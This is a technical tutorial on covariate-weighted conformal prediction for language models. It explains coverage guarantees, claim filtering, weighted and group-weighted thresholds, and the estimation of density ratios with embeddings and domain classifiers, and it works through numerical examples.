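# Covariate-weighted conformal prediction for language models when deployment prompts differ from calibration prompts

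## What a conformal guarantee promises, and why a change of prompts breaks it

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers, which contains the correct one with a probability the user fixes in advance, such as 90%. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, which makes it attractive for large language models, whose mistakes are hard to predict and whose confidence is a poor indicator of whether they are right.

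Conformal prediction needs calibration prompts that have known correct answers or fact-checked responses, and these prompts have to resemble the ones the system receives in use. Often they don't, because developers calibrate on a benchmark or on last year's traffic and users then ask about something else. Covariate-weighted conformal prediction is one way to correct for this. It weights each calibration prompt according to how common prompts of its kind are in deployment. This section describes the unweighted method first because the weighted method changes only one step of it.

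### One threshold from n scores

Most applications to language models use split conformal prediction, which sets a single threshold and leaves the model unchanged. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the general procedure. For a language model, it works as follows.

1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly a candidate answer y fits the model's output on prompt x. Larger is worse. The choice has to come before anyone looks at the calibration prompts.
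2. For each of the n calibration prompts, compute the score of the correct answer.
3. Add one more score, equal to infinity, and take the (1 − α) quantile of the n + 1 values, where α is the error rate the user will accept. This is the threshold. In practice it is the k-th smallest calibration score, with k equal to (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.
4. For a new prompt, keep every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

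With 99 calibration prompts and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The infinite score stands in for the new prompt's own score, which can't be computed without knowing the correct answer, so the procedure uses the worst possible value. This has almost no effect when there are many calibration prompts. With fewer than nine and a 90% target, however, the threshold is infinite, and the set is valid but useless because it contains every possible answer.

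The guarantee assumes exchangeability. A sequence of random variables is exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool. So if a team shuffles a log of prompts and labels the first few hundred, those prompts are exchangeable with the rest of the log.

Coverage is the probability that the set contains the correct answer. If the prompts are exchangeable and the scoring rule is fixed, the n calibration scores and the score of the new prompt's correct answer are exchangeable too. Leaving ties aside, the new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of how step 3 sets k. When it is among the k smallest, it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score,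 so step 4 keeps the correct answer. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α, and by the same count it exceeds this target by at most 1/(n + 1).

This argument does not depend on the quality of the model, so a poor model still has 90% coverage, but its prediction sets are larger.

### Sets of answers and filtered claims

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case because the candidate answers are given. In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) scored each option as one minus the probability the model assigned to it. They used LLaMA-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. At a 90% coverage target, the prediction sets held an average of 2.4 options in marketing and 3.7 in formal logic. The formal logic sets included nearly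 every option, which reflects how little the model knew about the subject.

Free-text answers have no such list. The usual solution is to sample several responses to the same prompt, group those that mean the same thing, and treat the groups as the options. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, ranks the groups by frequency and uses the rank of the correct answer as the score. A threshold of 2 then means returning the two most frequent answers. If the model never produces the correct answer, the score is infinite.

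Those infinite scores limit the coverage a sampled set can achieve. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) keeps such prompts in the calibration sample, because dropping them would change the distribution the guarantee refers to. It derives the lowest attainable error rate, which is roughly the share of calibration prompts for which no sample was correct. If that share is 12%, no threshold can achieve coverage much above 88%. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) also restricts its guarantee to error rates above such a minimum.

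*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) instead calibrates a rule that stops sampling once the set of responses very probably contains an acceptable one. Its guarantee holds with high probability over the draw of calibration prompts, whereas the split conformal guarantee holds on average over that draw.

Someone who asks for a long answer, such as a biography, wants one answer without false statements rather than ten alternatives. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used entailment to turn this into a conformal problem. An output is correct if the reference knowledge entails it. Each output therefore corresponds to the set of all statements that entail it, and the output is correct exactly when that set contains the reference. Deleting a claim makes the output vaguer, so more statements entail it and the set grows.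 An empty output claims nothing, so every statement entails it. Deleting claims therefore enlarges the set, as adding candidates does in multiple choice.

Claim filtering works on this principle. A language model splits the response into claims, and a scoring rule gives each claim a factuality score, which is higher for claims more likely to be true. The filter deletes claims that score below a threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto define the nonconformity score of the whole response as the lowest threshold at which every surviving claim is true.

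Suppose a response contains five claims with factuality scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the claims at 0.7 and 0.3 are false. Any threshold above 0.7 leaves only true claims, so the response's nonconformity score is 0.7. Such a threshold also removes the true claim at 0.6. The quantile of the nonconformity scores from n fact-checked responses, taken as in step 3, becomes the filter's threshold for new responses. By the same rank argument, with probability at least 1 − α, the filtered text has no false claim.

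Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets, covering biographies, Google queries and mathematics problems. They checked the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd-workers' judgements in earlier work. Over 1,000 random half-and-half splits, measured factuality stayed close to the target. For biographies, the share of responses free of false claims rose from under a third to about 80%, but the filter deleted about half of the claims. For mathematics, the share rose by about 15 points, and the filter deleted only a tenth of the claims. The guarantee covers only the truth of the claims that remain, so a filter that deletes every claim also meets it.

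### An average over one mix of prompts

A coverage of 90% is an average over both the draw of calibration prompts and the prompts that come later. A team calibrates only once, so its coverage may be above or below that average. For independent prompts and scores without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage varies across calibration samples according to a Beta distribution, with a mean of about 1 − α and a variance of about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). At a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 4 percentage points for n = 50 calibration prompts and 1 point for n = 1,000. Mohri and Hashimoto, who calibrated on 25 prompts at a time, saw a standard deviation of about 9 points, though some of that came from testing on only 25 prompts.

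More labels shrink this spread, but the guarantee is still an average over later prompts, so coverage depends on the mix of prompts in deployment. Suppose a support assistant gets 80% billing questions and 20% questions about contract law, and its threshold keeps the correct answer for 98% of the billing questions and 58% of the legal ones. Coverage is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%, which is the target. If the two kinds of question become equally common, coverage falls to 78%, even though the model, the threshold and the coverage for each kind of question are unchanged. If billing questions rise to 95% instead, coverage is 96%, and the sets are larger than they need to be.

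Legal questions have high scores and are rare among the calibration prompts. Once they become common in deployment, the n + 1 scores are no longer exchangeable, and the new prompt's score falls in the top tenth of the ranks more often than one time in ten. The 90% guarantee applied to the mix of prompts behind the calibration sample and does not carry over to the deployment mix.

Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift. The distribution of prompts changes, while the distribution of the correct answer given the prompt stays the same. Calibration pairs of a prompt x and its correct answer y come from P(x)P(y | x), and deployment pairs come from Q(x)P(y | x). *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) credits the setting to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira, and *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), by Tibshirani and colleagues, extended conformal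 prediction to it.

For a language model, the nonconformity score on any given prompt must have the same distribution in deployment as in calibration. This holds as long as the correct answers, the model, its settings and the scoring rule all stay the same.

That condition can fail even when the prompts stay the same. A new model version or a revised standard of correctness is enough to break it, and *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) finds that a different sampling temperature or numerical precision can also break it. Published tests do not always separate these changes from changes in the prompts. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that claim filtering can miss its target when the calibration claims come from another distribution, but in that experiment GPT-4 wrote the calibration claims and Qwen3-4B,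 a much smaller model, wrote the test outputs. At least part of the shortfall must come from the change of model, which reweighting prompts cannot undo.

### Calibrating on one subject and testing on another

Kumar and colleagues provided early evidence on a change of prompts, using 16 MMLU subjects from computer science, medicine and business, with at least 100 questions in each. They first calibrated on a random half of a subject's questions and tested on the other half. Over 100 such splits, coverage stayed close to the 90% target. Then they calibrated on one subject and tested on another. With a threshold from high school computer science, coverage on business ethics was only about 83%, or about 17 errors per hundred questions instead of the intended ten. Coverage changed less between subjects of similar content and difficulty, such as clinical knowledge, anatomy and high school biology.

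The seven-point drop understates the damage, because the model was weak and its nearly full sets left coverage little room to fall. When Kumar and colleagues calibrated on business ethics itself, the sets held 3.4 of the four options on average, and 3.4 options picked at random would include the right one 85% of the time. However, some subjects have as few as 100 questions, so the figure for any single pair is uncertain by several points, and the whole experiment concerns one model.

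In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models on six-option questions from 17 subjects, using all 272 ordered pairs of calibration and test subjects. For every model, the coverage of unweighted conformal prediction fell well below 90% on some pairs. For several models, the median coverage was below 90%, which means that at least half the pairs were under-covered.

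These older models are from the Llama 2 and Mistral-7B generation. A current model would get far more of the questions right and might show smaller gaps on the same benchmark. The same mechanism can still affect stronger models, because it requires only that some kinds of prompt have higher scores than others and that how often they occur changes.

Swapping one subject for another between calibration and deployment is the hardest version of the test, because the calibration sample then contains no prompts from the new subject. Live traffic more often shifts gradually, as the shares of different topics change. The calibration sample then still contains a few prompts on the topics that have become common, and reweighting relies on those few.

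## Reweighting the calibration prompts to set the threshold

Reweighting changes only how much each calibration score counts towards the threshold, leaving the model, scores and labels as they are. If medical questions make up three times as large a share of deployment prompts as of calibration prompts, each medical score gets a weight of three. The resulting threshold is roughly what the team would have got by calibrating on the deployment mix.

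A prompt's weight is the density ratio r(x), the probability of the prompt x in deployment divided by its probability in calibration. Teams usually have to estimate r, most often with a classifier trained on unlabelled prompts, but the theory starts from the case where r is known.

### The weighted threshold

Unweighted conformal prediction gives each of the n calibration scores and the extra infinite score a mass of 1/(n + 1). *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* makes the masses proportional to r instead. If the calibration prompts are X₁ to Xₙ, the new prompt is x, and T = r(X₁) + … + r(Xₙ) + r(x), then the score for Xᵢ has mass r(Xᵢ)/T and the infinite score has mass r(x)/T.

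1. Calibration score i gets mass r(Xᵢ)/T.
2. The infinite score gets mass r(x)/T, the test-point mass.
3. The threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of this weighted distribution. To find it, sort the scores, add up their masses from the smallest score upwards, and stop at the first score where the total reaches 1 − α.

The system then keeps every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold, as before. If the masses on the finite scores total less than 1 − α, the threshold is infinite, which is one reason to abstain. If r is the same for every prompt, all the masses equal 1/(n + 1) and the method reduces to the unweighted one. A team needs to know r only up to a constant factor, because that factor cancels in the fractions.

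Suppose a team has 1,000 calibration prompts, 800 general and 200 medical, but deployment prompts are 40% general and 60% medical. The scores of the correct answers are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6 for general prompts and between 0.2 and 1 for medical ones.

Without weights, the 90% threshold is about 0.60. All the general scores and half the medical scores lie below it, so it covers 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90% of calibration prompts. In deployment, the same threshold covers 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%, so users see 30 errors per 100 questions instead of the intended 10.

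The weights are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a general prompt and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for a medical one, and they sum to 1,000 over the 1,000 calibration prompts. If the new prompt is medical, T is 1,003, and the scores up to the threshold must have a total weight of at least 902.7. The general scores contribute 400, so the medical scores must contribute the other 502.7. At a weight of 3 each, that takes 168 medical scores, and the 168th smallest is about 0.87. This threshold gives 100% coverage for general prompts and 83% for medical ones, which brings the average over the deployment mix back to 90%.

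The threshold depends partly on the new prompt's own weight, so it can differ from one prompt to the next. For a general prompt, T is 1,000.5 and the threshold falls on the 167th medical score instead of the 168th. The difference is negligible here because the new prompt carries only 0.3% of the total weight if it is medical and 0.05% if it is general. Lin and colleagues, who apply the formula to language-model prompts, avoid recomputing the threshold for each prompt by replacing r(x) with a fixed number, by default the largest calibration weight. In the example that number is 3, so every prompt gets the medical threshold.

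### Why the guarantee survives

After a shift towards medical prompts, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank among the n + 1 scores. The weighted proof derives the new probability of each rank from a weaker condition than exchangeability.

Random variables are weighted exchangeable if their joint density is a product of one weight function per variable and a function g that ignores order:

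f(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁) = w₁(z₁) × … × wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) × g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁).

Ordinary exchangeability is the case where every weight function equals 1. Covariate shift also fits the definition. Let each z be a prompt x paired with its correct answer, with density p in calibration and q in deployment. If the draws are independent, their joint density is p(z₁) × … × p(zₙ) × q(zₙ₊₁). Only the distribution of prompts has changed, so q(z) = p(z) × r(x), and the joint density becomes p(z₁) × … × p(zₙ₊₁) × r(xₙ₊₁). The product of the p values doesn't depend on the order of the draws, so the first n weight functions are 1 and the last is r.

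The proof assumes that we know all n + 1 pairs but not which one contains the new prompt. If pair i is the new one, the joint density is the product of p over all the pairs, times r(xᵢ). The product is the same whichever pair is new, so it cancels, and the probability that pair i is the new one is r(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all n + 1 ratios.

For example, a bag might hold two pairs, one general and one medical. The chance that the calibration prompt is general and the new prompt is medical is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The chance of the reverse is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. So the odds that the medical pair is the new one are six to one, which is the ratio of the weights, 3 and 0.5.

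Given the bag, the new score is a random draw from the n + 1 scores, with the same probabilities that the weighted method assigns. A draw from any distribution is at or below that distribution's (1 − α) quantile with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for every bag, so it also holds on average over bags.

This quantile depends on the new prompt's score, which is unknown, so the method uses infinity in its place. This substitution doesn't change whether the correct answer passes. If the new score is above the quantile, raising it doesn't change the quantile, so the answer still fails. If the score is at or below the quantile, raising it can't lower the quantile, so the answer still passes. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α for any model, any fixed scoring rule and any number of calibration prompts, provided that r is correct up to a constant factor. The ratio must also be finite, so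 every kind of deployment prompt must have some chance of occurring in calibration (the overlap condition).

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* argues that weighted exchangeability makes the calculation feasible but is not needed for validity. The bag argument works for any joint density, including one where later prompts depend on earlier ones. Without the factorisation, however, the calculation requires knowing that density and summing it over every ordering of the data, and there are 3.6 million orderings for just ten pairs.

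The 1/(n + 1) limit on over-coverage no longer holds with weighting. Coverage can exceed the target by as much as the largest probability mass on a single score, which is about 0.3 percentage points in the example. The excess can be large when a few prompts carry most of the weight, and the prediction sets are then bigger than they need to be.

### The first demonstration

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 NASA observations of aircraft wing sections, predicting a sound level from five features, such as frequency and angle of attack. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression on a random quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and tested on the remaining half. They created the shift by resampling the test points with probabilities proportional to an exponential function of two of the features, so they knew r exactly.

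The target coverage was 90%. Average coverage was 90.2% without a shift, 82.2% with the shift and no weights, and 90.8% with the shift and the true weights. When Tibshirani and colleagues treated r as unknown and estimated it with a classifier, coverage was 91.0% with both logistic regression and random forests. Weighting made coverage vary more between trials because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size.

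The experiment confirms that the formula works when its assumptions hold, but the weights were easy to estimate because there were only five features and the artificial shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. Text embeddings have many more dimensions, and no one knows the true form of a shift in user traffic.

### An average over the mix, not a promise for each topic

At the weighted threshold of 0.87, the two-topic system meets its 90% target overall by covering 100% of general prompts and 83% of medical prompts. A doctor who asks only medical questions therefore gets 17 errors per hundred. That is much better than with the unweighted threshold, which covered half of medical prompts, but the 90% guarantee does not apply to medical prompts alone.

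A team that wants 90% coverage on each topic can calibrate each topic separately. The thresholds are then 0.54 for general prompts and 0.92 for medical ones.

| Threshold | General prompts | Medical prompts | Deployment mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, 0.60 | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| Weighted, about 0.87 | 100% | 83% | 90% |
| Separate, 0.54 and 0.92 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The separate thresholds also maintain their coverage if the topic shares change again, whereas the weighted threshold is set for one particular mix. If medical prompts rose to 90% of traffic and the team kept the old weights, coverage would fall to 85%. More generally, Angelopoulos and colleagues state in their textbook that coverage for every kind of input implies coverage under every covariate shift but is harder to obtain. Separate thresholds require enough labelled prompts for each topic, and a user's topic has to be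 known before the system can pick a threshold.

A guarantee can also cover many mixes of prompts without covering each individual prompt. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) develops claim filters whose threshold varies with the prompt and whose guarantee holds for a class of reweightings that the user chooses. If the class consists of weights that depend only on the topic, the guarantee covers every mix of those topics, including a mix with only one topic.

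In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied Mohri and Hashimoto's claim filter to long answers to medical questions, with an 80% coverage target and no shift between calibration and test prompts. Using one threshold for all responses gave 80% coverage on average, but 84% for the group with the lowest risk of false claims and 73% for the group with the highest. Their own method, which calibrates each group separately and also scores claims differently, gave 79% to 80% in every group.

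### When the topic shares are known

The two-topic example is simpler than most shifts because r depends only on the topic. The ratio for topic k is its share of deployment, qₖ, divided by its share of the calibration distribution, pₖ, so there is no need to estimate a density over all possible prompts. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024) study this case in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* and obtain much stronger results than the general theory provides.

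The method treats each topic's observed scores as its score distribution and mixes these distributions in the deployment proportions qₖ. The threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the mixture. If topic k has nₖ calibration prompts, each of its scores gets mass qₖ/nₖ. In the example, each general score gets 0.4/800 = 0.05% and each medical score gets 0.6/200 = 0.3%.

There is no mass at infinity unless a topic is missing from the calibration sample. Every new prompt gets the same threshold, and the system never has to know which topic a new prompt belongs to. In return, the guarantee falls slightly below the target:

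coverage ≥ 1 − α − max(qₖ/nₖ),

where the maximum runs over the topics that have calibration prompts. For the example this is 90% − 0.3% = 89.7%.

The bound holds for any fixed group sizes, so a team can choose how many prompts to label in each topic and doesn't have to match the proportions of its old traffic. With 500 general and 500 medical prompts, the largest loss drops to 0.12 points for the same labelling effort.

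A team can estimate the deployment shares from logs. Bhattacharyya and Barber show that estimating them from the topics of m unlabelled deployment prompts lowers the guarantee by at most 1/(m + 1), on top of the loss already given, which now uses the estimated shares. With 1,000 unlabelled prompts, the extra loss is at most 0.1 percentage points. A team can also choose to set all the shares equal, which makes the target an average over topics in which a rare topic counts as much as a popular one.

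When a topic has no calibration prompts, its whole share of deployment is treated as having an infinite score. Suppose 5% of deployment prompts concern law and the calibration sample has none. To cover 90% of all prompts, the threshold must then cover 94.7% of the other prompts. If the missing topics make up more than 10% of deployment, no finite threshold is enough.

Coverage can fall short of its target if even one topic has very few calibration prompts. In a simulation with an 80% target, Bhattacharyya and Barber gave one group a single calibration point and every other group 100. Coverage fell about as far as when every group had a single point, and the loss was substantial when there were few groups. They had placed the small group's scores near the threshold, where an error reduces coverage most, and they expect typical losses to depend more on the average group size.

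Having many small topics is less of a problem. With 50 equally common topics and five calibration prompts each, the guarantee allows a loss of (1/50)/5, or 0.4 points. A separate 90% threshold for each topic would be useless here, because it is infinite with fewer than nine prompts. Earlier bounds for estimated ratios are much looser when applied to topic shares. Bhattacharyya and Barber calculate that, for K equally common topics, those bounds allow a loss that grows like √(K/n). With 1,000 prompts split evenly among ten topics, that is ten points before constants, compared with 0.1 points for the group-weighted bound.

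Reweighting by topic assumes that the scores within each topic have the same distribution in calibration and deployment. If medical prompts shift from colds to drug interactions, their share of traffic may stay at 60% while their scores rise, and topic weights would not correct for this. Finer topics would help but would leave fewer calibration prompts in each.

### Weighted claim filtering

Weighted conformal prediction applies to claim filtering without new theory, because each fact-checked response already has a single nonconformity score. It gives the score of response i the mass r(Xᵢ)/T, uses the (1 − α) quantile as the threshold and deletes the claims that score below it. A response with twenty claims therefore has no more influence on the threshold than one with three, unless its prompt has a larger weight. An infinite threshold deletes every claim.

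If the scores in the two-topic example came from fact-checked long answers, the filter's threshold would rise from 0.60 to about 0.87. In deployment, the share of filtered answers without a false claim would rise from 70% to 90%. The higher threshold would also remove true claims with factuality scores between 0.60 and 0.87 from general answers, which already contained no false claims at the 0.60 threshold.

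The covariates x used to compute the weights can include the response and its factuality scores as well as the prompt, because the system has all of these by the time the filter runs. The distribution of the nonconformity score given everything in x must be the same in calibration and deployment.

Noh and colleagues used this freedom in a test with an artificial shift. They ranked the medical responses by a factuality score, then put more of the easy ones in the calibration pool and more of the error-prone ones in the test pool. A small classifier estimated r from summary statistics of the factuality scores and from the lengths of prompts and responses. They resampled the calibration set in proportion to r and ran their group-by-group filter on the result. Resampling approximates weighting, but the resampled set contains duplicates, so the exact theorem does not carry over.

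Setting a separate threshold for each risk group did not keep coverage at the target under this shift, because the responses had become harder within the groups too. At a 90% target, the correction raised coverage from 85% to 93% in the low-risk group, from 82% to 94% in the medium-risk group and from 88% to 89% in the high-risk group. At an 80% target, it raised coverage from 68% to 76% in the low-risk group and from 65% to 84% in the medium-risk group, but lowered it from 77% to 75% in the high-risk group.

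Noh and colleagues describe claim retention as comparable, which is true only of the high-risk group. At the 90% target, retention fell from 55% to 27% in the medium-risk group and from 57% to 35% in the low-risk group. Part of that loss was necessary to restore coverage, and the rest came from overshooting the target by three or four points.

*CoFact* also reweights the calibration data of a claim filter, and updates the estimated ratio as new prompts arrive.

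### Bounded losses instead of yes/no errors

Coverage counts a response with one false claim among thirty as the same failure as one that is entirely false. Conformal risk control replaces this yes/no error with a graded loss and keeps the average loss below a target α. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) requires that the loss have an upper bound B and never increase when the system becomes more cautious. In claim filtering, the loss can be the number of false claims that survive the filter divided by the number of claims in the original response. This loss meets both conditions, with B = 1.

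Let λ be the setting that controls caution, such as the filter's threshold, and Lᵢ(λ) the loss on calibration prompt i. Without a shift, the method picks the smallest λ for which the n calibration losses and one extra loss of B average at most α. Like the infinite score, B is the worst possible value, used in place of the new prompt's unknown loss. In a question-answering example, the loss was one minus the best word overlap between any returned answer and any reference answer. With 2,500 calibration questions and a target of 0.3, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 0.2996, with a standard deviation of 0.015.

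Under covariate shift, the plain average becomes a weighted one. For a new prompt x, the method picks the smallest λ for which

[r(X₁)L₁(λ) + … + r(Xₙ)Lₙ(λ) + r(x)B] / T ≤ α.

The expected loss in deployment is then at most α if the rule uses the true r. If the loss is 1 when the set misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise, the rule reduces to the weighted threshold.

If a filter threshold leaves an average loss of 2% on responses to the 800 general prompts and 12% on responses to the 200 medical prompts, the calibration average is 4%, and the threshold passes the unweighted check for a 5% target. In deployment, the average loss would be 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 12% = 8%. For a new medical prompt, the weighted check gives (400 × 0.02 + 600 × 0.12 + 3)/1,003, or 8.3%, so the threshold fails.

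The loss must never increase as the filter becomes more cautious, which rules out some natural choices. For example, the share of *surviving* claims that are false can rise when the filter deletes a true claim. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in the same 2022 paper that, for such non-monotone losses, the method's expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B whatever the target. They suggest replacing each prompt's loss with its largest loss at the current setting or any more cautious one, but this works well only if the original loss is nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead derives finite-sample bounds for these losses, including a weighted version for a known r, and notes that the bounds may need larger calibration samples to be informative when the ratios are large.

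Like the coverage guarantee, these limits on expected loss hold on average over calibration samples. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the weighted guarantee does not give the probability that a threshold set from a single sample will have an expected loss above α in deployment. It also describes risk control with an estimated ratio as an open problem.

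## Estimating the weights from embeddings and domain classifiers

In the two-topic example, the weights of 0.5 and 3 came from known topic shares. A team with real traffic usually has only the text of its n calibration prompts and a log of deployment prompts without correct answers. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart can estimate the ratio of a prompt's probabilities in the two sets directly. Estimating each probability separately and then dividing works badly because text varies in too many ways.

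### From unlabelled prompts to weights

Lin and colleagues apply this idea to language models in four steps.

1. Collect m unlabelled prompts from deployment.
2. Turn the prompts in both sets into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Lin and colleagues used a small public sentence encoder that produces 384 numbers per prompt.
3. Label the calibration prompts 0 and the deployment prompts 1, and train a domain classifier to predict the label from the embedding. They used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.
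4. For each calibration prompt, take the classifier's probability p that the prompt came from deployment. The weight is p/(1 − p) × n/m.

The formula in step 4 follows from Bayes' rule. Let P(x) be the probability of prompt x in calibration and Q(x) its probability in deployment. The pooled data contain n prompts from P and m from Q, so the probability that a prompt x in the pool came from deployment is

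p = mQ(x) / [mQ(x) + nP(x)].

The probability that it came from calibration, 1 − p, has the same denominator and nP(x) on top. Dividing the two gives

p/(1 − p) = (m/n) × Q(x)/P(x),

and multiplying by n/m leaves Q(x)/P(x), which is the density ratio r(x).

Suppose the team in the two-topic example collects 2,000 deployment prompts, 1,200 of them medical. The calibration set has 200 medical prompts, so the odds that a medical prompt in the pool came from deployment are six to one. Multiplying by n/m = 0.5 gives the weight of 3. The pool holds 800 general prompts from each set, so their odds are even and their weight is 0.5.

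Normalizing the weights into probability masses cancels the factor n/m, but keeping it until then allows a simple check that needs no labels. The true ratio averages 1 over the calibration distribution, so estimated weights with an average of 0.3 or 4 point to a faulty classifier. The team can also compare the weighted calibration prompts with the deployment prompts, again without labels, on simple features such as length or language. If the weights are right, the averages of these features should agree up to sampling error.

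Lin and colleagues found similar coverage with three sentence encoders and three kinds of classifier, so the choice of model for steps 2 and 3 may matter less than how the team fits the classifier and what information it receives.

### Calibrated probabilities and held-out prompts

The weight is a function of the domain classifier's predicted probability p, so p has to be accurate, whereas most classifiers only have to rank the right label first. If p rises from 0.98 to 0.99, the odds p/(1 − p) roughly double, from 49 to 99.

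In the example, the correct p for a medical prompt is 6/7, or about 0.86. A classifier that outputs 0.95 instead gives these prompts a weight of 9.5, and coverage rises to about 93%. A classifier that outputs 0.75 gives them a weight of 1.5, and coverage falls to about 86%. Both classifiers rank medical prompts above general ones, so they separate the two sets equally well on any ranking-based measure.

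A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the prompts to which it gives a probability of 0.8 come from deployment. Two common ways to improve calibration are Platt scaling, which passes the raw outputs through a fitted S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression, which fits an increasing curve of any shape. But calibration makes the weights right only on average over prompts that get the same probability. A perfectly calibrated classifier can give easy and hard medical questions the same probability, and so the same weight, even when the hard ones should get four times the weight of the easy ones.

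The weights should also come from a classifier that was not trained on the prompts it is weighting. A flexible classifier can memorise its training data and give every calibration prompt a p near zero, because each was labelled 0 in training. The weights then end up nearly equal, and the threshold moves towards the unweighted one. If the method also computes a weight for the new prompt, which was not in the training data, that weight is far larger than the calibration weights and can make the threshold infinite.

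One remedy is to train the classifier on other prompts from the same source as the calibration prompts. These need no correct answers, so they are easy to collect if the source is old traffic. *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Meghrazi and Li, 2026) does this with images, using 1,000 labelled images for calibration and 1,000 others to train the domain classifier. Training on separate data also simplifies the analysis, because the weight function is fixed before the calibration data are used.

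If there are no spare prompts, as with a small benchmark, the team can split the calibration prompts into five folds and weight each fold with a classifier trained on the other four. Near-duplicates, such as prompts built from one template, belong in the same fold, because otherwise the classifier would be trained on near-copies of the prompts it weights.

Some published experiments don't hold data out. Lin and colleagues train on the calibration prompts, but with shallow, heavily regularised trees that have little capacity to memorise. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* also fits its classifiers on the calibration points. Its random forests sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which gives an infinite weight, so the paper limits this probability to between 0.01 and 0.99. Even with no shift, the random forests found spurious differences between the sets, and coverage varied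 slightly more than with logistic regression.

### Topic shares and direct fitting

A classifier that sees only a prompt's topic reproduces the ratio of topic shares from the previous section. If the prompts have no topic labels, clusters of embeddings can take their place. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* shows when this simplification is exact. If the topic shares change but the prompts within each topic keep their distribution, the probability of x given its topic z is the same in both sets and cancels:

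Q(z)P(x | z) / [P(z)P(x | z)] = Q(z)/P(z).

The team then needs only the share of deployment prompts in each topic, not the prompts themselves. The same paper gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that cannot disclose which patients have a sensitive attribute but can say what fraction do. Similarly, a customer that won't release its prompts could report how many fall under each topic.

Other methods fit the ratio directly, without passing through a probability. Least-squares importance fitting looks for a weight function w with the smallest average squared error over the calibration distribution, ½E_P[(w(X) − r(X))²]. This looks impossible because r is unknown, but expanding the square gives

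½E_P[w(X)²] − E_P[w(X)r(X)] + ½E_P[r(X)²].

The last term doesn't depend on w. In the middle term, multiplying by r turns an average over calibration prompts into an average over deployment prompts, so it equals E_Q[w(X)]. The method therefore minimises

(1/2n) Σ w(Xᵢ)² − (1/m) Σ w(X̃ⱼ),

where the first sum runs over the calibration prompts and the second over the unlabelled deployment prompts X̃ⱼ. With one weight per topic, the solution in the example is again 0.5 and 3.

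Kullback–Leibler importance fitting instead maximises the average logarithm of w over the deployment prompts, subject to w averaging 1 over the calibration prompts. This makes the reweighted calibration distribution as close as possible to the deployment distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. With one weight per topic, this method gives the same weights as least squares. The two methods differ when the family of functions is too simple to contain the true ratio, because they then spread the error differently.

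Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026), in *KMM-CP*, skip the function and solve for the n weights themselves. Their method, kernel mean matching, maps every input to a long feature vector φ(x). It then chooses the weights that minimise

‖(1/n) Σ wᵢφ(Xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ φ(X̃ⱼ)‖²,

with each weight between zero and a cap and their average close to 1. The weighted calibration inputs then match the deployment inputs on average in every feature, as nearly as the cap allows.

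One study compared kernel mean matching with a logistic domain classifier on five sets of molecules, using 64-dimensional embeddings. The test molecules were the 15% farthest from the centre of each set, so the overlap was poor. Averaged over coverage targets from 50% to 90%, kernel mean matching came closer to the target on four of the five sets. On a set of compounds screened against HIV, coverage missed the target by 18.5 percentage points without weights, 29.7 with the classifier and 8.7 with matching. On a set about crossing the blood–brain barrier, coverage still missed the target by 32 points with matching.

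These results show that classifier weights can be worse than no weights when the two sets barely overlap, though text may behave differently from molecules. Kernel mean matching also gives no weight for a new input. Laghuvarapu and colleagues leave the test point's mass out when computing the threshold, and their guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

### What an embedding has to capture

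The theory of weighted conformal prediction uses the density ratio of the full prompt, while the classifier sees only a summary of it. A summary is enough under one condition: *given the embedding, the nonconformity score has the same distribution in calibration and deployment.*

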